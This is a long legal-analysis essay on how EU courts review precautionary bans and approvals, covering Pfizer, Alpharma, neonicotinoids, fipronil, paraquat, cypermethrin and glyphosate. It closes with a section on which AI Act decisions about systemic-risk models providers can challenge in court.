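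The probability of harm needed to justify a precautionary ban depends on how serious the harm would be. Suppose that losing a last-resort antibiotic would do a hundred times as much damage as banning a growth promoter. The ban would then be justified if the chance of losing the antibiotic exceeded 1%. At 3%, a minister could sensibly impose the ban even though a scientist could correctly call the loss improbable.

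The General Court spoke of a "critical probability threshold" but did not require the Council to put a figure on it, which makes the threshold hard to enforce. An authority that never states how much risk it accepts can look at the evidence first and then declare the risk too high. In practice, judges can only check whether there was a scientifically supported risk and whether the authority's view of its seriousness was plausible. Requiring a figure would not have helped with virginiamycin, because the committee itself said that nobody had measured how much resistance passed from animals to people.

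The court also limited its own review, as it usually does with complex assessments. In Alpharma, it went further than usual by holding that an institution's discretion extends "to some extent" to establishing the factual basis of its action. To balance this discretion, the General Court applied the duty of care from the Munich microscope case and treated a thorough scientific assessment as part of that duty (170–172). The later Tetra Laval test leaves less room for discretion over the facts.

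### When an institution disagrees with its experts

In Pfizer, the Council's main difficulty was that the expert committee had advised against urgent action. The General Court held that the committee's role was only advisory. Its members had scientific legitimacy, but that "is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority" (201). The Commission, by contrast, answers to the European Parliament.

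However, under paragraph 199, an institution that disregards the advice must give specific reasons for its own findings, compare them with the findings in the opinion and explain why it is disregarding the opinion. Those reasons must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion itself. An institution therefore cannot reject a toxicology opinion merely by pointing to consumers' concerns. It must either rely on other evidence of comparable quality or accept part of the opinion and explain why the rest does not follow from it.

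The Council tried to avoid this duty by arguing that SCAN advised the Commission and that its opinion could not affect the Council's own position. The court rejected this argument (193–195). The Council had endorsed the Commission's position, which rested partly on the opinion, and it had not asked anyone for an alternative risk assessment.

The Council still met the test, mainly by relying on the committee's findings while rejecting its conclusion. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana 2002), a commentary on the two judgments, the court found that the Council had "relied primarily on certain matters analysed in the opinion". The committee had acknowledged that resistance in *E. faecium* and *S. aureus* was a cause for concern, and it shared the general worry about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals. It had also said that a full assessment was impossible until someone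 measured how much resistance moved from animals to people. The committee concluded from this that there was time to wait, while the Council concluded from the same uncertainty that there was not.

One of the committee's two main reasons for waiting was that Danish hospitals had the problem under control. The court replied that resistance was a worldwide phenomenon and that the Council had to assess the risk for the whole Community. This reply was fair, because the committee had formally concluded only that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark.

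The committee's other reason was that monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance. Monitoring is a good safeguard when the harm stops once its cause is removed. But the court accepted that antibiotic resistance is "virtually irreversible", so by the time monitoring found it spreading among patients, a ban on virginiamycin might come too late to make the drugs effective again. The Council and the committee disagreed less about the biology than about how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

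The possibility of irreversible harm did not answer the committee's forecast that nothing would happen before the full assessment was ready, because irreversible harm may still be far off. The institutions relied on three scientific studies to support a link between the growth promoter and antibiotic resistance in humans, and the court held that they did not have to wait for more research. It also dismissed several arguments that the harm would be minor. Pfizer said that new antibiotics would replace any that failed, but the court thought it important for doctors to have a choice of drugs. Pfizer also said that the infections threatened only people with weak immune systems, and the court replied that protecting those patients was a legitimate aim.

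### The one-sentence opinion on the rats

Denmark's main new evidence was the rat experiment, and the institutions' handling of it was the weakest part of their case. SCAN had dismissed the study in a single sentence. The General Court held that this sentence was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The committee of national representatives could not provide one either, since it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The institutions had therefore taken the study into account without a proper expert opinion on it.

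The court said that this was permissible only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found the circumstances exceptional because the earlier SCAN opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments had given the institutions enough information to take the study into account. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, a journal article on the two judgments, criticises the court for applying its own requirements leniently. That criticism fits this point well, because the institutions will have an earlier opinion and the company's comments in most disputes, and those facts alone hardly make a case exceptional.

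The rule on departing from scientific advice offers a better defence of the result. Under that rule, the court measures the institution's reasons against those in the opinion, and SCAN's one unexplained sentence dismissing the study gave the institutions very little to answer. Committees that want politicians to take their dismissal of a study seriously have to explain it. Even so, the Commission could have asked SCAN for its reasons. The approaching deadline for deciding on Sweden's request does not seem a sufficient excuse for not doing so, since Denmark had made the study available in July, five months before the ban.

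### What the ban cost and whether it went too far

A measure that passes the test for precaution must also be proportionate. It must be suitable and necessary for its aim, it must be the least onerous of the suitable measures, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. In agricultural policy, however, the court finds a breach only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" (Alpharma, 324–325). The institution therefore has discretion both in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable and in choosing how to respond.

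The General Court treated cost-benefit analysis as a form of proportionality review for decisions on risk, not as a separate requirement. The Council therefore did not have to show that the monetary value of the expected health benefits exceeded the losses to Pfizer and the farmers. That calculation would have required the probability that antibiotic resistance would transfer from animals to humans, which nobody knew. The court could still review whether the institutions had considered the disadvantages and whether a milder measure would have achieved the same result.

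Because of the ban, Pfizer lost the European feed market for virginiamycin, and farmers lost an additive that made animals grow on less feed and was reputed to prevent disease and reduce farm waste. The obvious milder measure, which SCAN had in effect recommended, was to keep virginiamycin on sale while scientists monitored resistance and finished their research. Whether this would have protected health equally well depends again on whether resistance could be reversed once monitoring detected it.

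Several features of the regulation made it easier to defend. The Council had banned only four of the eight antibiotics at issue, so farmers still had alternatives. Countries without their own ban had six months to adjust. The Commission had to review the measure within two years, so the ban was at least formally provisional. The court upheld it as proportionate to the aim of protecting human health. *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), which reproduces the court's press release, reports the same conclusion for both companies.

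Pfizer could point to thirty years of use of its growth promoter without a proven case of harm. That record is limited evidence of safety, because doctors in most countries hardly used streptogramins and would have had little chance to notice if the drugs had stopped working. The French experience supports Pfizer better, since French doctors had prescribed pristinamycin for decades and SCAN reported no ill effect from the growth promoter. But French hospitals had not yet had to rely on streptogramins as a last resort against vancomycin-resistant bacteria, which was the situation the Council feared.

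### Alpharma and the missing opinion

Alpharma, an American company, was the only producer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area and its largest seller there. The product had come under suspicion because of Sweden's request, not Denmark's safeguard measure, which concerned virginiamycin. SCAN gave no opinion on bacitracin zinc before the ban. The committee that coordinated the Commission's scientific advice had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due to report in mid-1999, about six months after the Council acted.

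| | Pfizer (T-13/99) | Alpharma (T-70/99) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Virginiamycin | Bacitracin zinc |
| What prompted the ban | Denmark's safeguard measure and Sweden's request | Sweden's request |
| Expert committee's view | Advised that Denmark's urgent ban was not justified | No opinion on this substance |
| What the institutions relied on instead | Findings in the committee's own opinion and three further studies | Committee opinions on other antibiotics and reports by international, Community and national bodies |
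| Result | Ban upheld | Ban upheld |

The General Court applied the rule it had used for the rat study. An institution assessing particularly complex scientific facts may withdraw an additive without consulting the competent committee only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (Alpharma, 213). The court accepted that the institutions had a sufficient scientific basis because they could draw on existing expert work on related antibiotics and on resistance in general. They were entitled to take a "horizontal" approach and exclude from feed all products that doctors also used to treat people.

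Reasoning by class makes biological sense, because bacteria that resist one antibiotic in a family can resist the others. But the evidence for a class may fit some members poorly, and an opinion on the individual substance would show this. Alpharma argued that losing bacitracin zinc as a medicine would have no serious consequences for human health. The court answered that the institutions have broad discretion to decide what level of risk is appropriate for society. This answer is less satisfying than those it gave Pfizer, because whether doctors need a drug is largely a factual question that the committee could have answered.

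Alpharma also complained that the Council had not heard it. The Court of First Instance held that the right to be heard in proceedings against a particular person does not extend to a legislative procedure leading to a general measure, even one that directly and individually concerns the company (388). UPS could rely on that right because the Commission had banned a specific merger. A company affected by a general ban must rely more on the duty to obtain a proper scientific assessment, which makes the lenient treatment of that duty in Alpharma more serious.

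### The Commission's own rules on precaution

The Commission published a Communication on the precautionary principle in February 2000, while both cases were pending. It divides decisions about risk into assessment by scientists, management by political authorities, and communication with the public. The Commission may consider precaution once a scientific evaluation has identified a risk but cannot determine it with sufficient certainty. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent and non-discriminatory, take account of benefits and costs, and remain open to review as the science develops. The Communication gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

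A communication is not legislation, but the General Court held in Alpharma that institutions may adopt guidelines on how they will use their discretion, and that judges will then check, on the basis of equal treatment, whether a measure follows them (140). The Communication appeared more than a year after the ban, so it could not have guided the Council in 1998. The court nevertheless treated it as codifying the law as it stood at the time, and largely confirmed its principles. Later in 2000 a Council resolution likewise declared that the precautionary principle applies to human health as well as to the environment (Agence Europe, *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7860*).

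The General Court did not follow the Communication in every respect. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, a European University Institute working paper, points out that the Communication confines precaution to risk management, so scientists are supposed to deliver a neutral assessment before politicians apply their values. The court kept the two stages but treated the choice of an unacceptable level of risk as part of risk assessment. Paskalev argues that the court also allowed the institutions to weigh the evidence differently in view of what was at stake.

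Paskalev thinks this was an improvement, because scientists and regulators ask different questions of the same data. A careful scientist does not assert an effect without good evidence and may leave merely possible effects out of the conclusion. If politicians may consider precaution only after scientists have confirmed a risk, this scientific caution can prevent measures to protect people's health. For example, SCAN's finding of no new evidence of transfer was scientifically reasonable, but it did not settle whether the Community should run the risk.

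An authority may read weak evidence as strong because it dislikes the product. The rule on departing from expert advice reduces this risk by requiring the authority to explain why it reads the evidence differently, in scientific terms that the company, its experts and the judges can examine.

### Politics, science and the judges

Scholars have criticised the Pfizer judgment both for demanding too little of the EU institutions and for demanding too much. Paskalev reports Corkin's view that the court required so little evidence that institutions could usually make their measures safe from review, even when they received inconvenient advice. Chalmers thought the court had placed too heavy a burden of justification on institutions that want to depart from their advisers' advice, and Fisher feared that the judgment would make it harder for institutions to react to the unexpected.

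The two sides are partly describing different things. The institutions have a wide choice of what to decide, as Corkin says, but they must justify their decision thoroughly, as Chalmers says. In FEDESA, an earlier case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice treated the lack of scientific agreement almost as permission for the Council to choose. The Pfizer judgment has 519 paragraphs, roughly ten times as many as FEDESA, and much of it examines who said what about resistance and whether the Council distorted what they said.

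Paskalev describes this as reviewing the validity of the reasoning without deciding whether it is sound. The court asked whether the Council had collected the available evidence, reported the committee's opinion fairly and drawn a conclusion that the evidence could support. It did not decide whether virginiamycin endangered patients. He compares the judges to peer reviewers, who test an article's argument without repeating the experiment.

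The comparison is helpful but slightly overstates what judges can do. A reviewer in the same field can notice that a control group is missing or that an experiment used an unrealistic dose, even if nobody has pointed it out. Judges without scientific training depend on the parties to find such flaws. Pfizer was well placed to do this because it had scientists, money and a product to defend. A patients' group that wanted a stricter measure might lack all three, and might also lack standing. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* makes the related argument that understanding how closely EU courts in general review uncertain assessments requires looking at the institutions in which judges work as well as the formulas in their judgments.

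A court that tests the reasoning can still detect a conclusion that contradicts the committee's data, a study that the institution quotes selectively or an unexplained finding, because these all show up in the documents. The titanium dioxide classification failed because the expert committee's opinion had a gap of this kind. This review cannot detect a bad experiment that no one has challenged if the assessment based on it is careful, complete and well explained.

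Segnana defends the court's division of labour on democratic grounds. He argues that when scientists cannot establish whether a risk is real, they have no special authority to decide whether society should accept it. This argument is convincing for the choice between banning virginiamycin and waiting, but less so for questions such as whether the rat study added anything, which experts were better placed to answer. The judgment gave the institutions some latitude on both kinds of question, although the democratic argument supports it only for the choice of policy.

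Chalmers and Fisher worried about the effect on later decisions, and Paskalev thinks events proved them right. After 2002 the EU created more expert agencies, and it became very hard for the Commission to match their scientific reasoning when it disagreed with them. He writes that institutions effectively never departed from their advisers again. This is an overstatement, since he himself discusses Gowan, a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Justice upheld restrictions on a pesticide that went beyond the expert advice. But institutions do have an incentive to follow their experts, because they can then usually defend a decision by citing the expert opinion, whereas disagreeing requires them to produce a scientific argument of their own. The court designed the rule to keep political authorities responsible for decisions about risk, but it may encourage them to leave those decisions to their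 advisers.

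## Precautionary measures upheld and annulled since Pfizer

Pfizer and Alpharma both lost, so their cases show only why a court would uphold a precautionary measure, not why it would annul one. The most useful comparison is from 17 May 2018, when the General Court upheld EU restrictions on three insecticides and annulled most of the restrictions on a fourth.

### Two judgments on bees

In 2012 the Commission decided to review four insecticides after misuse of pesticides had led to the loss of bee colonies. Three were neonicotinoids made by Bayer and Syngenta (clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid), and the fourth was fipronil, made by BASF. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's expert agency on food risks, to assess the danger to bees. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the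 restrictions* (2018), the Commission barred the neonicotinoids from about 100 crops in May 2013, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. It made exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering, and banned all non-professional use. In August it confined fipronil to greenhouses and to the seeds of a few vegetables harvested before they flower, such as leeks and onions.

Bayer and Syngenta argued that the evidence was too incomplete. EFSA had been unable to finish several parts of its assessment in the roughly eight months it worked on it. But since 2011 the law had required that bees' exposure be negligible or that the substance have no unacceptable effects on colonies. Three new studies had also found that doses too small to kill a bee could reduce the share of foraging bees returning to the hive or affect the development of bumblebee colonies.

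The General Court's judgment, available on the free case-law database BAILII, deals with a gap in the science. Everyone agreed that a colony suffers if enough individual bees die, but they disagreed about how many. The Commission, following EFSA, put the limit at 3.5% of the colony. Bayer mentioned 7%, and a study by Syngenta's employees put it above 20%. In a hive of 40,000 bees, 3.5% is 1,400 deaths and 20% is 8,000. Without choosing a figure, the court held that the Commission could act before anyone had established one.

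The judges checked what they could. Bayer argued that home gardeners could use the products safely, citing a survey in which it said about 80% of people always or mostly read pesticide labels. The court looked at the survey, found that the figure was 66%, and accepted that amateurs were more likely than professionals to ignore the instructions.

Bayer and Syngenta lost on every point, including Syngenta's claim for at least €367.9 million in damages. Bayer appealed and lost again in May 2021. The Court of Justice held (judgment on BAILII) that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle presupposes scientific uncertainty. The Commission did not have to wait for studies that were still under way, and Bayer's right to be heard did not entitle it to time for new experiments.

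BASF won its challenge to the Commission's restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The General Court held that this omission itself breached the precautionary principle.

### What the Commission had left out

Both sets of restrictions came out of the same review under the same law, and the same agency assessed the same kind of harm. The missing assessment of consequences is therefore the most likely explanation for the different results. The comparison is imperfect because EFSA's findings on fipronil differed from those on the neonicotinoids, and the annulment does not settle whether the fipronil findings were strong enough.

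The Commission had also done little to assess the effects of restricting the neonicotinoids. It had discussed the planned restrictions with the Member States at several meetings between January and April 2013. Some countries had already restricted the substances, and none of them reported damage to farming or the environment. The General Court allowed the Commission to treat the lack of such reports as a sign that any damage was insignificant. The court also took into account that countries could grant exemptions, and that farmers in some of them had managed without the products before. The Commission admitted in an internal note that it had no complete overview of the alternatives, but the court thought that compiling one for the whole EU would have been impossible.

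Syngenta objected, reasonably, that "if one does not look one will not find", since a government that has not monitored the effects of a ban has little to report. Even so, the duty is easy to fulfil under the judgment. The Commission needs some record, made before it decides, that it considered the adverse effects of the measure and of inaction, but it does not need to express either in money.

In Pfizer, the General Court treated the weighing of costs and benefits as part of proportionality. After BASF, even a proportionate measure can be annulled if nobody weighed its costs and benefits beforehand. BASF gained little from the judgment, because the ban on selling and sowing seeds treated with fipronil stayed in force. BASF did not sell treated seeds, so it had no standing to challenge that ban. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that the judgment would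 not affect growers, because BASF had decided not to seek renewal of fipronil as a seed treatment.

### Withdrawing a licence when nothing has changed

In March 2000 the Commission ordered Member States to withdraw the licences for a group of amphetamine-like appetite suppressants. Artegodan and other manufacturers sued, and in November 2002, eleven weeks after Pfizer, the General Court annulled the decisions (T-74/00). It found that the Commission had no power to take them. Even with that power, the Court held, the Commission could not have withdrawn the licences, because there were no new data on the drugs, which it had reviewed in 1996 and left on the market. By 2000, experts expected slimming drugs to work over the long term, and they had applied this newer criterion to the old evidence.

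The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003 only because the Commission lacked the power to act, so the finding about new data is the weaker precedent. The judges in the Bayer case still relied on that finding to decide who has to prove what. A company that applies for approval must prove that its substance meets the criteria. If the Commission wants to withdraw an approval before it expires, the Commission bears a light burden of proof. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about the substance, but does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

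Similarly, a learner must show that she can drive to get a licence. An authority that later wants to take it away must have a reason, such as a failed eye test, but does not have to prove that she will crash. In the Bayer appeal, the Court of Justice held that the standard of proof is no higher for a substance already on the market. It also held that the Commission may open a review without new scientific knowledge, but needs new data to withdraw or amend the approval.

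In Artegodan, the General Court also extended the reach of precaution by calling it a general principle of EU law, which covers health and consumer protection as well as the environment, as Paulini (2020) explains in *Fact or Fiction?*, an article on the EU's pesticide rules.

### Two restrictions that survived

Gowan, which sold the fungicide fenarimol, challenged a directive that approved the chemical for only 18 months and only on a few crops. Animal studies had suggested that fenarimol could disrupt hormones, and international tests for such effects were still in development. In December 2010 the Court of Justice accepted that the concerns were more than hypothetical and upheld the restrictions (C-77/09).

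Earlier that year the Court had ruled on MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese (C-343/09). The Parliament and the Council had limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The Commission had not proposed such a limit, and Afton, a producer, argued that the legislators had ignored the Commission's impact assessment and lacked adequate evidence of harm. The Court held that the assessment did not bind the legislators, but that they had to show they had considered all the relevant factors. The law also provided for the limits to be revised once a test method was available.

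Afton is in tension with BASF, because the legislators in Afton could depart from an impact assessment, while the Commission lost in BASF for not having made one. The two are consistent if the duty is to consider the consequences of a measure without having to reach any particular conclusion about them. Afton also concerned a political choice by elected legislators, to which courts usually defer more than to a Commission regulation.

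### Approving too readily

EU courts can also rely on the precautionary principle to annul a decision that is too lenient. In December 2003 the Commission approved paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller that Sweden had banned. Sweden sued, and in July 2007 the General Court annulled the approval (T-229/04). The file did not address research on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease, and a field study in Guatemala had found that a worker's exposure exceeded the level EU scientists considered acceptable.

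The judgment set a demanding rule, which the General Court repeated in the Bayer case. Solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is, in principle, enough to justify refusing approval. The Commission may approve a problematic substance with restrictions on its use only if it is first established "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the restrictions will make the substance safe enough.

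Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, offers a theory of why courts can do this. If decisions on risk relied only on scientific proof and economic costs, technical agencies could make them. The EU gives political institutions broad discretion over these decisions because they have to decide which uncertain risks society should accept. She argues that this discretion comes from the precautionary principle and the social considerations around it, so precaution is also an "inner limit" on that discretion.

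Judges may not be able to enforce the limit, because the Treaty demands a high level of protection but not the highest possible, which gives them no fixed standard to apply. Leonelli finds that they look instead for a "quantitative threshold", such as the exposure level in the paraquat case, and tend to let the decision stand when there is none. In 2007, for instance, the Commission relaxed the rules on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, so that meat from some infected flocks could be sold after testing. France objected that the tests missed cases, but in 2011 the General Court held that the Commission could accept a somewhat higher risk (T-257/07). Leonelli considers this restraint legally defensible, but she thinks it overlooks the purpose of precaution, which is to debate whether a risk is worth taking. She thinks regulators and legislators should have that debate.

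### From a French garden shop to cypermethrin

Blaise (C-616/17) began with a criminal trial. Activists had damaged weedkillers containing glyphosate in a shop in Ariège, southern France, and argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide regulation violated the precautionary principle. The local court referred the question to the Court of Justice. Among other things, the activists objected that companies supply the safety studies for their own products, that regulators neglect the "cocktail effects" of combined ingredients, and that finished products are exempt from long-term toxicity tests.

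In October 2019 the Court found nothing that affected the regulation's validity. It held that legislators must give authorities enough information to assess health risks, and that the regulation did so. Paulini objects that the Court tested the regulation's general adequacy "in a vacuum", without considering how it had worked in practice. A Parliament committee had found that the EU's pesticide rules were among the strictest in the world, but that both the rules and their implementation needed improvement.

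Her criticism is fair, but judges reviewing a law's validity can hardly annul it because officials apply it badly. Bad application should be contested by challenging individual approvals, and Blaise helped such challenges because the Court had upheld the regulation partly by interpreting it as imposing strict duties.

EFSA had identified critical areas of concern with cypermethrin, a common insecticide. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, lists these as high risks to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and other insects and similar animals outside the treated field. In 2021 the Commission still renewed the approval until January 2029, with conditions meant to reduce these risks (EU Law Live, *General Court upholds approval renewal of cypermethrin despite identified risks*). Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), a campaign group, asked the Commission to reconsider, and sued when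 it refused. The General Court dismissed the action in February 2024, holding that the Commission, as risk manager, can impose measures that reduce a risk to an acceptable level (Agence Europe, *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe's action*).

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal (C-316/24 P). According to *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), a letter to the Commission from PAN Europe, on the winning side, the Commission may set aside EFSA's critical concerns only if solid evidence shows that the conditions it attaches to approval will make the substance meet the approval criteria. It adds that the General Court had not checked whether the conditions were realistic, or whether anyone had assessed the product's long-term toxicity, a requirement the judges derived from Blaise.

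The cypermethrin judgment annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider the approval, not the approval itself, although PAN Europe's press release declared the substance "illegally re-approved". The judgment still goes further than Leonelli's account would have predicted, because the Court did not need to find that the Commission had exceeded a numerical limit. It was enough that the Commission had relied on protective measures without showing that they would work. The Court did not decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which fits Leonelli's view that judges avoid that question.

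### Glyphosate and the extensions

If the assessment for renewing a pesticide's EU approval is late for reasons outside the applicant's control, the Commission extends the old approval before it expires. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled in favour of three organisations that had challenged such extensions: PAN Europe over dimoxystrobin, Pollinis over boscalid and the German foundation Aurelia Stiftung over glyphosate. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances* reports that the court considered extensions provisional and exceptional. According to PAN Europe, the Commission must look at each case and allow only the time strictly needed to finish the assessment.

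Dimoxystrobin, for example, stayed on sale for years because the review of whether to renew its approval was unfinished. The disputed extension was its seventh, and the Commission refused renewal in 2023.

When Aurelia Stiftung won its judgment on the extension of glyphosate's approval, the extension no longer applied, because the Commission had renewed the approval for ten years in 2023. In September 2026 the foundation sued again, now for failure to act, claiming that the Commission refuses to implement the judgment (APA-OTS, *Glyphosat*, 2026). It is unclear what implementing the judgment would involve, since the renewal has replaced the extension.

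The larger dispute is over the renewal itself. Two groups of organisations asked the Commission to review it in January 2024 and later went to court. Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), written by one of the applicants, reports that the General Court heard its case in April 2026 and had not given judgment by 30 October. The cypermethrin ruling is of limited help to these applicants because EFSA reported no critical area of concern for glyphosate in 2023, so the Commission did not have to justify disregarding a warning. The organisations have to show that EFSA's own assessment was defective, which is harder before judges who will not redo the science.

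### How an environmental group gets to court

Companies can usually challenge a restriction on their own product, but a group that objects to an approval will rarely meet the standing conditions for private applicants. Under Regulation 1367/2006, however, a qualifying environmental organisation can ask the Commission for an internal review of an act it has adopted and, if the Commission refuses, challenge the refusal in court. Until a 2021 amendment, this procedure covered only measures of individual scope.

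This indirect route has drawbacks. The organisation must set out its scientific case in the request, because it cannot add new grounds in court. If it wins, the court annuls the refusal and the Commission must answer the request again, while the product stays on sale. The cypermethrin judgment came about four years into an approval that lasts roughly seven. Getting the evidence can also be slow. ClientEarth went to court in August 2021 after the Commission rejected its request for access to documents on cypermethrin and another pesticide. The hearing took place in July 2025, after a long suspension.

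The other challenges to lenient decisions depended on a government bringing the case or on chance. Sweden could challenge the paraquat approval because Member States do not have to show any stake in the outcome. The Blaise defendants reached the Court of Justice because the police had charged them with a crime.

A bill before the Parliament could narrow the route further by making some pesticide approvals indefinite. Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reports that the Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027, and that 52 scientific and medical organisations from 16 countries have warned of health risks. At each renewal, the manufacturer has to prove that the substance still meets the criteria. Without renewals, a substance would normally leave the market only after a mid-term review, where the Commission bears the burden of proof.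 Environmental groups would also lose the regular renewal decisions they can now challenge.

### What the annulments have in common

| Case | Measure | Evidence of risk | Defect alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artegodan (2002) | Licences for appetite suppressants withdrawn | Old data, newer criterion | No power, no new data | Annulled |
| Paraquat (2007) | Weedkiller approved | Exposure above the accepted level, research on Parkinson's disease | Studies ignored, approval too lenient | Annulled |
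| Afton (2010) | Limits on a fuel additive | Uncertain health effects | Too little evidence, impact assessment ignored | Upheld |
| Gowan (2010) | Fungicide limited to a few crops and 18 months | Possible hormone disruption | Restrictions not justified by the science | Upheld |
| Bayer (2018, appeal 2021) | Neonicotinoids restricted | EFSA findings with gaps, three new studies | Incomplete assessment, consequences not weighed | Upheld |
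| BASF (2018) | Fipronil restricted | EFSA findings | Consequences not weighed | Mostly annulled |
| Blaise (2019) | The pesticide regulation itself | General criticism of testing | Rules leave risks unassessed | Upheld |
| Extensions (2025) | Three expiring approvals prolonged | Renewal assessments unfinished | No assessment of each case | Refusals to review annulled |
| Cypermethrin (2025) | Insecticide renewed with conditions | Critical concerns from EFSA | Unproven conditions, long-term toxicity not shown to be assessed | Refusal to review annulled |

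The defects in the annulled decisions are mostly omissions that a judge can find by reading the file. In the paraquat case, the Commission ignored relevant research. In the later titanium dioxide case, the expert committee ignored the clumping of particles. The Commission did not weigh the consequences of restricting fipronil. For cypermethrin, it departed from EFSA's warnings without adequate support, and nobody had shown that a proper assessment of long-term toxicity existed. In Artegodan, the defect was the reversal of an earlier assessment without new data.

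The courts annulled none of the restrictions in the table on the ground that the risk was too uncertain. They examined that complaint in Afton, Gowan and Bayer, as they had in Pfizer and Alpharma, and rejected it each time. Five cases do not prove much. If judges rejected the institutions' evidence in half of all such cases, the institutions would win five in a row only about 3% of the time, so review that strict is unlikely. If judges rejected it in one case out of five, the same run would happen about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with occasional annulments.

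Even that calculation is valid only for a random sample, and these cases are well-known judgments. Most are about pesticides, and two concern legislation. The table leaves out disputes such as those over the fungicide mancozeb and over smoke flavourings, on which the General Court ruled in October 2025 and November 2026. The total is also small. The General Court closed 1,527 cases in 2025 alone and had 63 environmental cases pending at the end of that year, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*. Nobody sues over most precautionary measures, and a company may decide not to sue because it knows the evidence against its product is strong.

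A more systematic study supports the same conclusion but has similar limits. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 EU laws and judicial decisions and found that the courts were more consistent than the legislators and required plausible evidence of a potential hazard. The cases were chosen to test a theoretical framework, not at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a company or a campaign group will win. They can still show which defects the courts consider serious enough to annul a measure, since one annulment is enough to show that.

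## The AI Act decisions on systemic-risk models that can be challenged

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can question the companies that make the most capable AI models, test their models, request that they withdraw a model from sale and fine them up to 3% of their turnover. The EU courts will not hear a challenge to every one of these steps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review all decisions that the Commission takes under the Act "in accordance with the TFEU". This means the usual conditions apply, so a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can challenge only an act that distinctly changes its legal position. No EU court has yet applied this test to the Act's rules on such models, so which steps can be challenged has to be inferred from the Act's wording and older case law.

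### The models and the duties

A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other products, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

The Act adds stricter rules for models that pose systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear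 incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's development, as RGPD's *Article 55* sets out. It must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

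### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of this work. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so a company would sue the Commission whichever of the two the Act names.

| Step | Basis | Can the provider challenge it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Designation as a systemic-risk model | Article 52 | Yes |
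| Rejection of arguments against classification | Article 52 | Probably |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Article 90 | No |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Probably |
| Decision requesting access to the model | Article 92 | Yes |
| Requested mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | Article 93 | Probably |
| Decision making commitments binding | Article 93 | Yes, but it will rarely want to |
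| Interim measures | 2026 procedural regulation | Yes |
| Opening of proceedings, preliminary findings | Article 101 and the 2026 procedural regulation | No |
| Fine | Article 101 | Yes |
| Code of Practice and guidelines | Article 56 and others | No |

The first decisions that can be challenged concern whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the criteria. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

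A designation clearly changes the provider's legal position, because it brings the Article 55 duties with it. It is less clear whether rejecting a provider's arguments against classification does too. A court would probably hear a challenge to a rejection, because the Act lets a provider argue that its model should not be in the category, and the rejection keeps the model there. The Commission could object that the model entered the category when it crossed the threshold, so the rejection changed nothing.

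A designated provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after its designation, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong to designate it therefore has to sue within the usual two-month time limit.

A request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider must supply and by when (European Commission, *Article 91*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". That phrase comes from competition law, where a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers wrongly. To compel an answer there, the Commission must adopt a formal decision, which the company can challenge.

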